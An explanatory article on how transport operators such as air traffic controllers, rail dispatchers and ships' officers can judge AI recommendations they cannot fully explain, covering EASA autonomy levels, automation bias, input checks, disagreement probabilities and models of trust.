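# Training transport operators to judge AI recommendations they cannot fully explain

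## Operators, recommendation systems and the limits of explanation

A recommendation system is software that proposes an action and leaves the decision to a person. In transport, that person is a trained operator, such as an air traffic controller, rail signaller, flight dispatcher, pilot or ship's officer. Some systems follow a short list of written rules, which an operator who doubts the advice can go through. Others use a model fitted to past data, or an optimiser that compares more plans than anyone could read, and the operator may have only a minute or two to accept or reject the result. An opaque recommendation is one whose grounds the operator cannot reconstruct in the time available.

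### Who decides what

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots headings, altitudes and speeds. In cruising flight, the required separation is usually five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Air traffic managers plan traffic flows hours ahead. They compare how many flights will want a runway or a block of airspace with how many the controllers there can handle, and if there are too many, they hold departures on the ground or reroute flights. The difference between the two jobs matters for advice because a poor flow plan causes delays and overworks controllers but can usually be fixed in time, whereas a poor heading can bring two aircraft too close together within minutes.

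An airline's flight dispatcher works on the ground, planning a flight's route, fuel and alternate airports, then monitoring the flight until it lands. A rail signaller sets routes by moving the points and clearing the signals, and a train dispatcher in the control centre decides which train goes first when the timetable is disrupted. On some railways, one person does both jobs. A ship's officer of the watch chooses course and speed under the international collision rules, and the ship may need a long distance to turn or stop. Pilots make some decisions of all these kinds, but have less time to make them.

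### One recommendation, from data to screen

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including co-authors from Deutsche Bahn, Swiss Federal Railways and the Portuguese air navigation service, describes rail control rooms where staff keep dense timetables running by changing a train's speed, path or platform. For example, a late express and a punctual regional train could be due to reach the same stretch of single track at about the same time.

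The software starts from inputs: train positions, the timetable, track closures. From these it predicts what will happen under each plan. If the regional train goes first, the express loses another 4 minutes behind it; if the express goes first, the regional train waits 5 minutes at its platform. The software then searches the possible plans for the one with the lowest cost. The quantity that an optimiser minimises or maximises is its objective function, and here it might be weighted minutes of delay,

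$$C = \sum_i w_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the delay that the plan adds to train $i$ and $w_i$ is how much a minute of that train's time counts. With a weight of 3 for the express and 1 for the regional train, the plans cost 12 and 5. So the screen shows "hold the regional train" at the top of the list, with the other plan below it. The dispatcher accepts, or rejects or changes the proposal, which is an override.

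Even in this toy case, the ranking depends on a forecast. It reverses if the express would lose less than 1 minute 40 seconds behind the regional train. The ranking also depends on the software's inputs. Mussi and colleagues expect people to test proposals against priorities and context that the system lacks, in a loop where either the person or the software can suggest a plan and the other can examine it.

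Operators have little time to judge a recommendation. Power-grid engineers use a "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an effect minus the time the action takes. If the regional train leaves at 8:10 and the signaller needs a minute to set the route, the dispatcher must decide by 8:09. If the proposal appears at 8:07, the dispatcher has two minutes to judge it.

The harm a wrong recommendation can do depends on what lies between the decision and the vehicle. On a railway, the interlocking, a separate mechanism with fixed rules, blocks conflicting routes whatever the dispatcher accepts. An air traffic controller's instruction to a pilot does not pass through such a mechanism. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.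 They compare the usual 80 to 99 per cent accuracy of fitted models with the strictest rail safety level, which tolerates fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The two figures measure different things, but no choice of units would close the gap.

### Why the operator cannot explain it

Three different obstacles can stand between an operator and the grounds of a proposal, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

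Some recommendations come from a learned model whose internals have no readable meaning. For example, whether a climbing aircraft will clear another depends on how fast it climbs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists predicting climb and descent rates as a use case. A neural network that predicts these rates would pass its inputs through thousands of fitted numbers, none of which stands for "heavy aircraft" or "hot day". The air traffic controller can see the predicted rate but not why the network produced it.

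Software can explain a prediction after it is made, for instance by estimating how much each input contributed. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that such explanations represent the model's reasoning and are not the reasoning itself. SHAP, a common method of this kind, is likely to mislead when the inputs are correlated, as they often are in transport data. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that the only safe course for now is to use a model that people can read from the start, such as a linear regression or a decision tree.

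That advice does not help with the second obstacle, the size of the search. Anybody can read the junction's one-line objective function, but ten trains can pass through the junction in 3,628,800 different orders. If each train also has a choice of three platforms, there are about 214 billion combinations. A dispatcher can't check them all. Most are useless and good software discards them in bulk, but the dispatcher can't retrace that process either.

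Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants, that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, considering more dimensions and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether the result is acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when better methods exist.

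The remaining obstacle is data that the operator cannot see. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles, and when to merge it with its neighbour. According to Mussi and colleagues, the information for these decisions is spread across several platforms. They describe an AI system that would monitor the traffic, predict when the sectors need to change and recommend a plan. The system might, for example, recommend a split at 14:20 because the air force is about to activate a training area and flights will crowd into the remaining airspace. The rule is simple, but the recommendation will baffle a supervisor until they see the air force's notice.

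Real systems combine these. In the junction example, the 4-minute forecast may come from a learned model, the plan from a search, and notice of a track closure from a feed that the dispatcher never opens.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems in aviation by how much authority the person keeps. Its 2024 paper starts at Level 1, and its later paper for a conference of civil aviation directors adds a Level 0 below that (EASA, 2026).

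| Level | What the software does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the operator and no link to decisions | Not in play | Sorting recorded data in the background |
| 1A | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | A predicted flight path on a display |
| 1B | Supports the choice between actions | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot confirms or amends |
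| 2A | Decides and acts under the operator's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, and shares out tasks with the operator as it goes | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the operator steps in on an alert | Limited | One person overseeing a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | An operation with no person involved |

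EASA places recommendations at Level 1B, whether the software offers many options, a few, or just one to confirm. The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear when a system carries out a plan automatically after the operator clicks "accept". The person made the decision, which suggests 1B, but EASA also counts the automatic execution of a person's decision under 2A, while noting elsewhere that automatic action can occur at Level 1. If in doubt, applicants should assume the higher level.

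The levels do not reflect how opaque the advice is. A readable decision tree and a deep neural network are both 1B if they propose and a person chooses. The 2024 paper also classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so a conventional optimiser gets no level, even though it may be just as hard to retrace. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that would widen the scope to include symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3, with comments due by 12 August.

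"Full authority" at 1B specifies who may decide, but not whether that person has any grounds for deciding. EASA itself writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

An operator who cannot explain a recommendation must still decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave later research much of its vocabulary for this decision. Their central claim is that trust guides how people use automation when its complexity, or an unforeseen situation, makes complete understanding impractical, as is the case with an opaque recommendation.

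Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. A flight dispatcher may expect a routing tool to find good routes around thunderstorms without having opened it today. Reliance is what the operator does with the system, mainly accepting or rejecting its advice. A dispatcher who files the proposed route relies on the tool, but may have little trust in it and file the route because six other flights are waiting. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance also comes in degrees, though they mostly treat it as on or off to keep the discussion manageable. For example, a dispatcher who takes the route but adds fuel partly relies on the tool.

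Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. For example, a controller's trust is calibrated if they correctly expect the system to predict climbs well for airliners and poorly for military jets. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) applies the same requirement to automated driving, where trust determines when people let the car drive.

The words "in the conditions at hand" matter because engineers design and test a system only for certain conditions, called its operational domain. For a tool that advises ships' officers on entering a harbour, the domain might be winds up to 25 knots, with a lower limit when a strong current runs across the entrance. EASA allows for limits that depend on one another in this way. Outside the domain, the software may keep producing proposals that look no different on the screen. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that engineers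 can detect when input data has drifted away from the training data. Deciding what to do next is harder, because retraining the model may also mean revising the domain.

Too much reliance takes two forms. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available information, as when an officer makes the recommended turn to starboard although a fishing boat is in plain view on that side. Complacency is checking a system less often than its reliability warrants. Suppose a signaller compared every proposal with the track diagram in the first month but now checks only one in fifty, although one in twenty is wrong. That signaller has become complacent, even on a day when all the advice is good. Bainbridge expected this of anyone whose automatic system had run acceptably for a long time. She doubted the standard remedy of making operators keep a log, because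 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice, as when a controller who has seen several false conflict warnings dismisses a true one. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. That looks like under-reliance, but she does not record whether automatic control did the job better. If it didn't, the operators had some justification for switching.

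### Bainbridge's irony

The broader argument of Bainbridge's paper is about how automation affects the operators who remain. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The most important of these is taking over when something goes wrong. Operators rarely have to do this, and it is difficult when they do, but the routine work that used to prepare them for it is now automated.

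Bainbridge described several ways automation can weaken operators' ability to take control. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may become a novice again. People also become slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. Operators in manual control keep the current state of the process in mind, but this understanding takes time to build, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has to act without it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need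 the greatest investment in training.

Her operators mostly supervised automatic control, whereas a dispatcher with a recommendation system still makes every decision, so the dispatcher's skills should fade less. But she also wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly and in a less coordinated way than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in working them out. She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Much of this is reasoning supported by a handful of studies, and only measurement can establish how fast skill fades in transport work.

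Bainbridge gave the obvious answer, which is more training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her term "irony" to that answer as well, because training, procedures and better design can also enlarge the problem they were meant to solve.

Bainbridge thought that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the person who has to monitor those decisions has an impossible task. That seems right if the task is to confirm that the computer has found the best plan. But a dispatcher who cannot tell whether holding the regional train is the best of 214 billion combinations can still see that the train has a free platform to wait at, and can ask whether 4 minutes is a believable forecast for the express. The practical question is how much more a person can learn about a system's advice without being able to explain it.

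## How an operator checks one unexpected recommendation

A dispatcher plans to send the regional train first, but the software recommends holding it. The dispatcher can't retrace the software's search, but can still check the facts that went into it, the limits the plan must respect and the plan's effect on the next few trains.

Checking takes time and helps only if the operator can tell good advice from bad. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) works through a made-up case in which a decision aid is right 70 per cent of the time and its user, working alone, 60 per cent. The user thinks about each piece of advice and accepts half of it, choosing no better than chance. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to find an answer and is right only 40 per cent of the time. Together they score 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55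 per cent, worse than either alone. If the user accepts 70 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong, the score rises to 66 per cent, still below the 70 per cent from accepting everything. A user who accepts 90 per cent of the right advice and 10 per cent of the wrong would score 68 per cent even with an aid that is right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent working alone.

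### Seven checks

The order below is a matter of reasoning, not experiment. Quick comparisons with known facts come before judgements about the future.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs current and correct? | A mistyped number, an old position, a missing track closure | Bad reasoning from good data |
| Is the situation inside the operational domain? | Advice for conditions that nobody tested | Errors on ordinary days, and odd conditions that nobody listed |
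| Does the proposal break a hard limit? | A forbidden or impossible plan | A permitted plan that is merely bad |
| Do independent sources agree? | An error peculiar to the system | An error that the sources share |
| What happens next if the operator follows it? | A solution that causes a later problem, or works only if every forecast is right | Effects outside the operator's area |
| Can the operator undo it? | How much an undetected error would cost | The error itself |
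| How much time is left? | How many of these checks are possible | The error itself |

Software that works perfectly still produces wrong outputs when its inputs are wrong. *Air Accident Report* (2019), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a Boeing 737 that took off from Belfast in July 2017 with an outside temperature of −52°C in its flight management computer, when the real temperature was 16°C. Combined with a routine thrust reduction, the wrong entry left the engines at 60 per cent of their maximum rated thrust, and the aircraft struck a light 29 metres beyond the end of the runway. The computer was calculating thrust, not recommending an action, but a recommendation system would be just as vulnerable to a wrong temperature. Anyone who looked at the number could have spotted the mistake, because −52°C is normal at cruising height but implausible on the ground in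 July.

But people often don't check. In a later 737 incident, a radio call distracted the commander, and neither pilot checked the thrust setting. The AAIB concluded that the existing barriers against such errors were not fully effective and that only a technical barrier was likely to improve matters. After the Belfast incident, it had already asked the US regulator, in *Safety Recommendation 2017-016*, to require software that cross-checks the temperature entry. Software should therefore check as many inputs as it can, leaving the operator to check those it cannot compare with anything, such as a track closure someone has just reported by telephone.

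The operator checks the operational domain by comparing the conditions with the system's written limits. The ship's officer with the harbour tool, for example, needs to check the current as well as the wind. Written limits are never complete, though, and operators fill the gaps from experience.

A plan can also respect every hard limit and still be unsafe. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors graded two experimental programs, Hawk and Falcon, on simulator exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, a UK air traffic service. Neither program let aircraft come closer than the required separation, yet both failed on safety. In Hawk's latest test, the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure separation".

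Ensuring separation means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A controller who expects it to get above the other in time could clear it all the way up, and might well be right. The safer method is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft, so that the two stay separated even if the aircraft climbs slowly or the pilot responds late. The operator should therefore check whether a plan would still be safe if the forecast were wrong, and how it would affect traffic further on. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that programs with simple reactive rules may solve a local conflict but create a more severe one downstream.

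Sources are independent only if they can go wrong separately. A track diagram and a recommendation system that take train positions from the same sensors will both show the wrong position when those sensors are wrong. A second program is a weaker check than it appears, even if it has its own data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that separately built versions of a program do not fail independently. Learned models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. Together, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

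A person may be a better second source than another model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. The tasks concerned AI safety, so the gap could be different in a control room.

A plan that the operator can undo is safer to accept. A controller can replace one heading with another in seconds, but a dispatcher cannot easily recall a train from a single-track section. The operator also needs a rough idea from the start of how much time is left, because that determines how many checks they can make. A controller with 15 seconds should probably check only the hard limits and what happens next, because those checks guard most directly against a collision.

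Some errors pass every check. At the junction, the express might lose only 1 minute 30 seconds behind the regional train, not the forecast 4 minutes. The train positions are correct, the day is ordinary, the plan is legal and nothing goes wrong afterwards. The regional train should have gone first, but the mistake adds only half a weighted minute of delay (5 instead of 4.5). Many of the errors that pass the checks on limits and consequences will be small inefficiencies like this. Errors that the operator shares are more dangerous. If a faulty sensor gives the software and the dispatcher the same wrong information, the recommendation will match what the dispatcher expected, and the dispatcher will see no reason to check it.

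### How controllers judge their present tools

Air traffic controllers already work with software that is often wrong. Their tools predict conflicts between aircraft but, according to Carvell and colleagues, do not suggest how to resolve them. To study how controllers use these tools, Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also interviewed 12 controllers, and instructors at a training college, for about an hour each.

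One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never conflicts, and that the skill was to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought that 90 per cent of a tool's output was "spot on" and watched more carefully in situations where it had misled them before. Both figures are impressions and may refer to different tools. Both controllers had learned where a tool was weak, which is more useful for judging a single warning than knowing the tool's average accuracy. Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "trust contours".

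A second paper by Procter and Rouncefield, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), describes what controllers draw on when they doubt a tool. They recognise "edge cases", situations in which they or their colleagues have learned to check the tool's output. They use what they know about how the tool works, and they compare its output with that of their other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

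An operator who recognises an edge case is checking the operational domain from memory. This can cover weaknesses missing from every manual, but only if someone has met them before and talked about them. Controllers in the same "watch", a group that works the same shifts, exchange such knowledge all the time, but they would have none about a new recommendation system. Comparing tools is a check against other sources, and it has the weakness already described if the tools share data. The two papers describe what controllers do but do not count the errors that controllers catch or miss.

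### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk and Falcon come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. In the project's simulations, they control the traffic themselves. In real operations, a program like these might control a sector under a controller's supervision, or only recommend instructions for the controller to accept or reject.

Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training material. Some of its rules keep aircraft apart, while others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Hawk chooses only the next instruction. Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points and levels. Its optimiser tries many variations of the plans, keeps the better ones and tries similar ones to find safe, efficient paths that bring each aircraft out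 of the sector as agreed.

In January 2025, the assessor found both programs unsatisfactory in safety, controlling and planning. Falcon passed only in coordination, which here means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. Hawk failed coordination too, but in August, after its developers revised the rules, it passed everything except safety. Because these grades are human judgements, Carvell and colleagues tested how far instructors agree. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by the programs, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59. The instructors agreed with each other about as much on the programs as on the trainees.

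Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud as they watched the programs Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display marked its "relevant aircraft", the ones that limited what the program could safely do with it. For Falcon, the display also drew the plans for all of these aircraft. A list showed the latest instructions from either program.

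Knowing which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant helped the controllers understand why it acted as it did. In one case, Hawk treated a flight called TomJet as relevant because an aircraft behind it was flying 12 knots faster. At that speed difference, the second aircraft would gain only one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers dismissed the danger. They had found that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups without examining its decision tree. If Hawk had left out a relevant aircraft, the fault would have been more serious, because Hawk would have overlooked a possible conflict.

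The controllers could not work out from the display why Hawk kept giving headings to a flight called AKK8 when, in their view, the flight could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave them more to check, but one controller found the plans "a lot to interpret". The controllers often judged both programs below professional standards, and repeated poor plans made them more negative.

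These findings are preliminary. The controllers watched simulations and commented on them, but did not have to accept or reject instructions while responsible for live traffic. The paper does not report how many took part or measure whether the display helped them notice wrong instructions. It does show controllers quickly checking a program by deciding for themselves which aircraft matter, then comparing those with the ones the program has marked.

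### What disagreement implies

An operator may find nothing wrong with a recommendation and still prefer another answer. If the choice is between two options, such as which of two trains goes first, the operator can use basic probability theory to work out how much weight to give the disagreement.

Let $a$ be the probability that the system is right and $h$ the probability that the operator is right, and assume for now that their errors are independent. This requires the operator to choose an answer before looking at the recommendation. The two disagree when exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the operator wrong with probability $a(1-h)$, and the reverse happens with probability $h(1-a)$. Therefore

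$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $h = 0.90$, this is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. The system is wrong in one case in 20 overall, but in almost one in three of the cases where it and the operator disagree. The error rate is higher in these cases because the calculation excludes the cases where the two agree, which include most of those the system gets right.

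Now suppose that conditions are unfamiliar and the system's accuracy falls to 0.80, while the operator's stays at 0.90. The probability that the system is right is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so the operator is more likely to be right. But unusual conditions may be difficult for the operator too. If $h$ falls to 0.75, the probability that the system is right rises to 0.57. Leaving the operational domain is a reason to trust the system less, but it favours the operator's judgement only if the operator is more accurate than the system in those conditions.

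In real decisions, people tend to keep their own answer when an AI disagrees with them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions between two options, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, but none from transport. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21 per cent of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 per cent, so it was right in about 62 per cent of disagreements. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of the disagreements where it was right, and rejected it in 80 per cent of those where it was wrong. There is little other evidence of this kind. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that researchers rarely created explicit disagreements between people and AI.

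### What each mistake costs

Keeping one's own answer can be sensible even when the system is more likely to be right, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is right, given the disagreement. Let $L_a$ be the loss from accepting wrong advice and $L_r$ the loss from rejecting right advice. Accepting has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_a$, and rejecting has an expected loss of $pL_r$. Accepting is better only if

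$$p > \frac{L_a}{L_a + L_r}.$$

If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the threshold for accepting is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. A probability of 0.68 is well below that. If wrongly rejecting causes 10 minutes of delay and wrongly accepting causes the equivalent of 100, the expected delay is 32 minutes for accepting and about 7 for rejecting. The system would have to be right in about 98.9 per cent of cases to justify accepting its advice over the judgement of an operator who is right 90 per cent of the time.

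The ratio depends on the action. If the operator can easily undo the plan, accepting wrong advice might be only twice as bad as rejecting right advice. The threshold is then 0.67, and a 0.68 chance of being right is just enough. When the advice is to stop or slow down, rejecting right advice may be ten times as bad as accepting wrong advice. That lowers the threshold to 0.09, so even advice with a 0.31 chance of being right is worth following. For certain collision warnings, the rules do not leave this calculation to the pilot.

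An operator won't do this arithmetic while an aircraft is waiting for an instruction. It is more useful beforehand, when an organisation decides which kinds of advice its operators should reject if in doubt. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* similarly compares error rates and the consequences of errors to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

### Shared data, more options and unknown accuracy

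The formula assumed independent errors, but people and software often make errors on the same cases. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studies this problem in breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays for a human reader. The paper gives the probability that both miss a cancer as the product of their separate probabilities of missing it, plus a covariance that is positive if both tend to miss the same cancers.

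Suppose instead that one in ten decisions at the junction is hard. The system is wrong in 2 per cent of easy cases and 32 per cent of hard ones, and the dispatcher is wrong in 5 and 55 per cent. Their overall accuracies are still 0.95 and 0.90, but both are wrong in 1.85 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent if their errors were independent. They disagree less often, and when they do, the system is right with probability 0.72 instead of 0.68. The change is larger when they agree, because about 21 in 1,000 of their shared answers are now wrong, instead of about 6.

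When an operator and the system use the same data, the operator may also count the same evidence twice. A dispatcher may conclude from the screen that the express is running late, then treat the system's advice as confirmation although it came from the same data. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this "correlation neglect". In the paper's mathematical model, a person who does this can make worse decisions with an informative but weak AI than with none if the AI's information overlaps substantially with their own. When there is little overlap, the advice always helps.

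With more than two options, the operator and the system can disagree and both be wrong. If there are so many wrong options that the two would almost never pick the same one, the system's probability of being right falls only slightly, from 0.68 to about 0.66, and neither is right in about 3 per cent of disagreements. It matters more that several options may be good. A dispatcher and an optimiser assigning ten trains to three platforms will often produce different plans that would both work. Disagreement is then weak evidence of error, and the dispatcher should ask whether the system's plan is acceptable rather than whether it matches their own.

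The hardest number to obtain is $a$, because the operator needs the accuracy under the conditions of the case at hand. An overall accuracy of 95 per cent is consistent with about 97 per cent in ordinary conditions and 80 per cent in the unfamiliar tenth of cases. An organisation would also need to see about 270 correct recommendations in a row under the relevant conditions to be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below the 1.1 per cent that the tenfold cost ratio allows.

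A record of disagreements can help a little, even if nobody knows who was right. If two independent advisers are each right with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) turns this around to estimate accuracy from the disagreement rate, $\delta$:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - 2\delta}\right).$$

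If a dispatcher and a system disagree on 18 per cent of decisions, the estimated accuracy of each is 90 per cent. This estimate depends on assuming that they are equally accurate, so it cannot show which is better. If they make some of the same errors, they will disagree less, and the estimate will overstate the accuracy of both.

### A third course

An operator can sometimes do something other than accept or reject a recommendation, such as wait for new data, take a safe holding action or ask a colleague. These options may play the same role as a medical test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which describes doctors who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. The paper derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing is the best choice when the probability falls between them.

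Waiting is worthwhile if its expected loss is smaller than that of the better immediate choice. In the example with losses of 10 and 100 minutes, rejecting the advice had an expected loss of about 7 minutes. If a two-minute wait would show where the express is and settle the decision, the dispatcher should wait. The wait must end before the last time to decide, and the situation must not get worse in the meantime. A train can stand at a platform, but two aircraft on converging paths keep getting closer, so the controller needs a holding action, such as stopping a climb at a safe level. The operator must check the holding action in the same way, because a ship that slows down to gain time may lose steering in a strong wind.

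A colleague can help a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose the colleague is right 90 per cent of the time, like the operator, and chooses without seeing the recommendation. If the colleague sides with the system, the two human opinions cancel out and the system's probability of being right returns to 0.95, which is high enough to accept even if a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. If the colleague sides with the operator, the probability drops to 0.19. Asking reduces the expected loss from about 7 minutes to 4, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than about three minutes of delay.

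Real colleagues are less independent than that. Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person supported the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right and 53 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. By these averages, a colleague's support would raise the probability that the AI is right only from 0.62 to 0.68.

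The share of correct decisions was still about 4.5 percentage points higher under the second-person rule than when people were shown the AI's advice, because the AI was usually right and people on their own rejected too much good advice. But that comparison treats all errors as equally bad. By the same averages, in every 100 decisions people who saw the advice accepted about 3 wrong answers and rejected 14 right ones, while following the rule meant accepting 7 wrong answers and rejecting 6 right ones. If accepting wrong advice is more than about twice as bad as rejecting right advice, the rule does more harm than good. If it is ten times as bad, an operator whose colleague sides with the system should still look for a safe way to wait, and reject the advice if there is none.

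## How trust in a recommendation system is built, lost and acted on

An operator who has no time to check a recommendation and no colleague to ask has to rely on trust, which is their expectation of how good the system's advice usually is. Trust comes partly from the operator's own experience of the system and partly from what other people report, and either can mislead. Trust alone does not determine what the operator does.

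### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the reasons for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A flight dispatcher might trust a routing tool because its routes have avoided thunderstorms all summer (performance), because it uses the latest radar picture (process), or because the airline bought it to avoid storms (purpose). If the airline had bought it to save fuel, the dispatcher would have less reason to trust it on a stormy night.

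People also infer one ground for trust from another. A dispatcher who has seen many good routes may conclude that the method is sound without knowing how it works. Lee and See expect trust with only one ground to be more fragile than trust with several. When a recommendation is opaque, the operator can see little of the process and has to base trust mainly on the system's record, so a few bad results can undo it.

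A single level of trust doesn't suit a tool that predicts airliner climbs well and military climbs poorly. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for trust that changes as conditions do. The controllers Procter and Rouncefield interviewed had both kinds of trust, since they knew the situations in which each tool tended to mislead them.

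### Trust and self-confidence

People who don't use a system must do the job themselves, so their choice depends on their confidence in their own ability as well as their trust in the system. Lee and Moray studied this in two experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run the plant's pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the experimenters introduced faults. In the 1992 experiment, trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually. The 1994 experiment compared participants' trust in the controllers with their confidence in their own manual control.

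In general, people used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when it didn't. Each person also leaned towards one or the other. If $T$ is trust and $S$ is self-confidence, a simplified version of the rule is to use the automatic controller when

$$T - S > b,$$

where $b$ is the lead that trust needs before this particular person gives up manual control. Lee and Moray's full model, which also followed changes over time, accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

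Two dispatchers can therefore trust a tool equally and treat its advice differently. If both rate their trust at 0.8, a newcomer with a self-confidence of 0.6 will tend to accept the advice, and a veteran at 0.9 will tend to reject it. The veteran is right to do so only if the 0.9 is accurate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review evidence that people often overestimate their own competence, especially on tasks that look easy. They also cite a route-planning experiment in which the gap between trust and self-confidence again predicted who took control, and people were biased towards their own abilities. To make the comparison well, a trainee needs to know their own accuracy as well as the system's.

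### A model of trust after each success and failure

Most studies measure trust once, at the end. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model how it changes from one outcome to the next. Their model keeps two running totals, $A$ for good experiences and $B$ for bad ones, which define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Predicted trust is the average of that distribution:

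$$T = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $A$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $B$. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, $w_f$ was larger than $w_s$. The weights below, $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 6$, are only illustrative.

| Stage | $A$ | $B$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After 1 failure | 22 | 8 | 0.73 |
| After 66 more successes | 88 | 8 | 0.92 |

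One failure lowers trust by more than 20 successes can restore. This is partly because people give failures more weight, but some of the effect would remain if the weights were equal. With both weights set to 1, a failure after 20 successes still lowers trust from 0.92 to 0.88, whereas another success would have raised it by only 0.003 because it adds little new information. Recovery then takes 11 successes, compared with 66 when failures carry extra weight. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports a similar pattern in people who worked with a table-clearing robot. The higher their trust was, the more of it they appeared to lose after a failure.

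The heavier weight also has a lasting effect. If the system is right with a constant probability $r$, trust in the model settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}.$$

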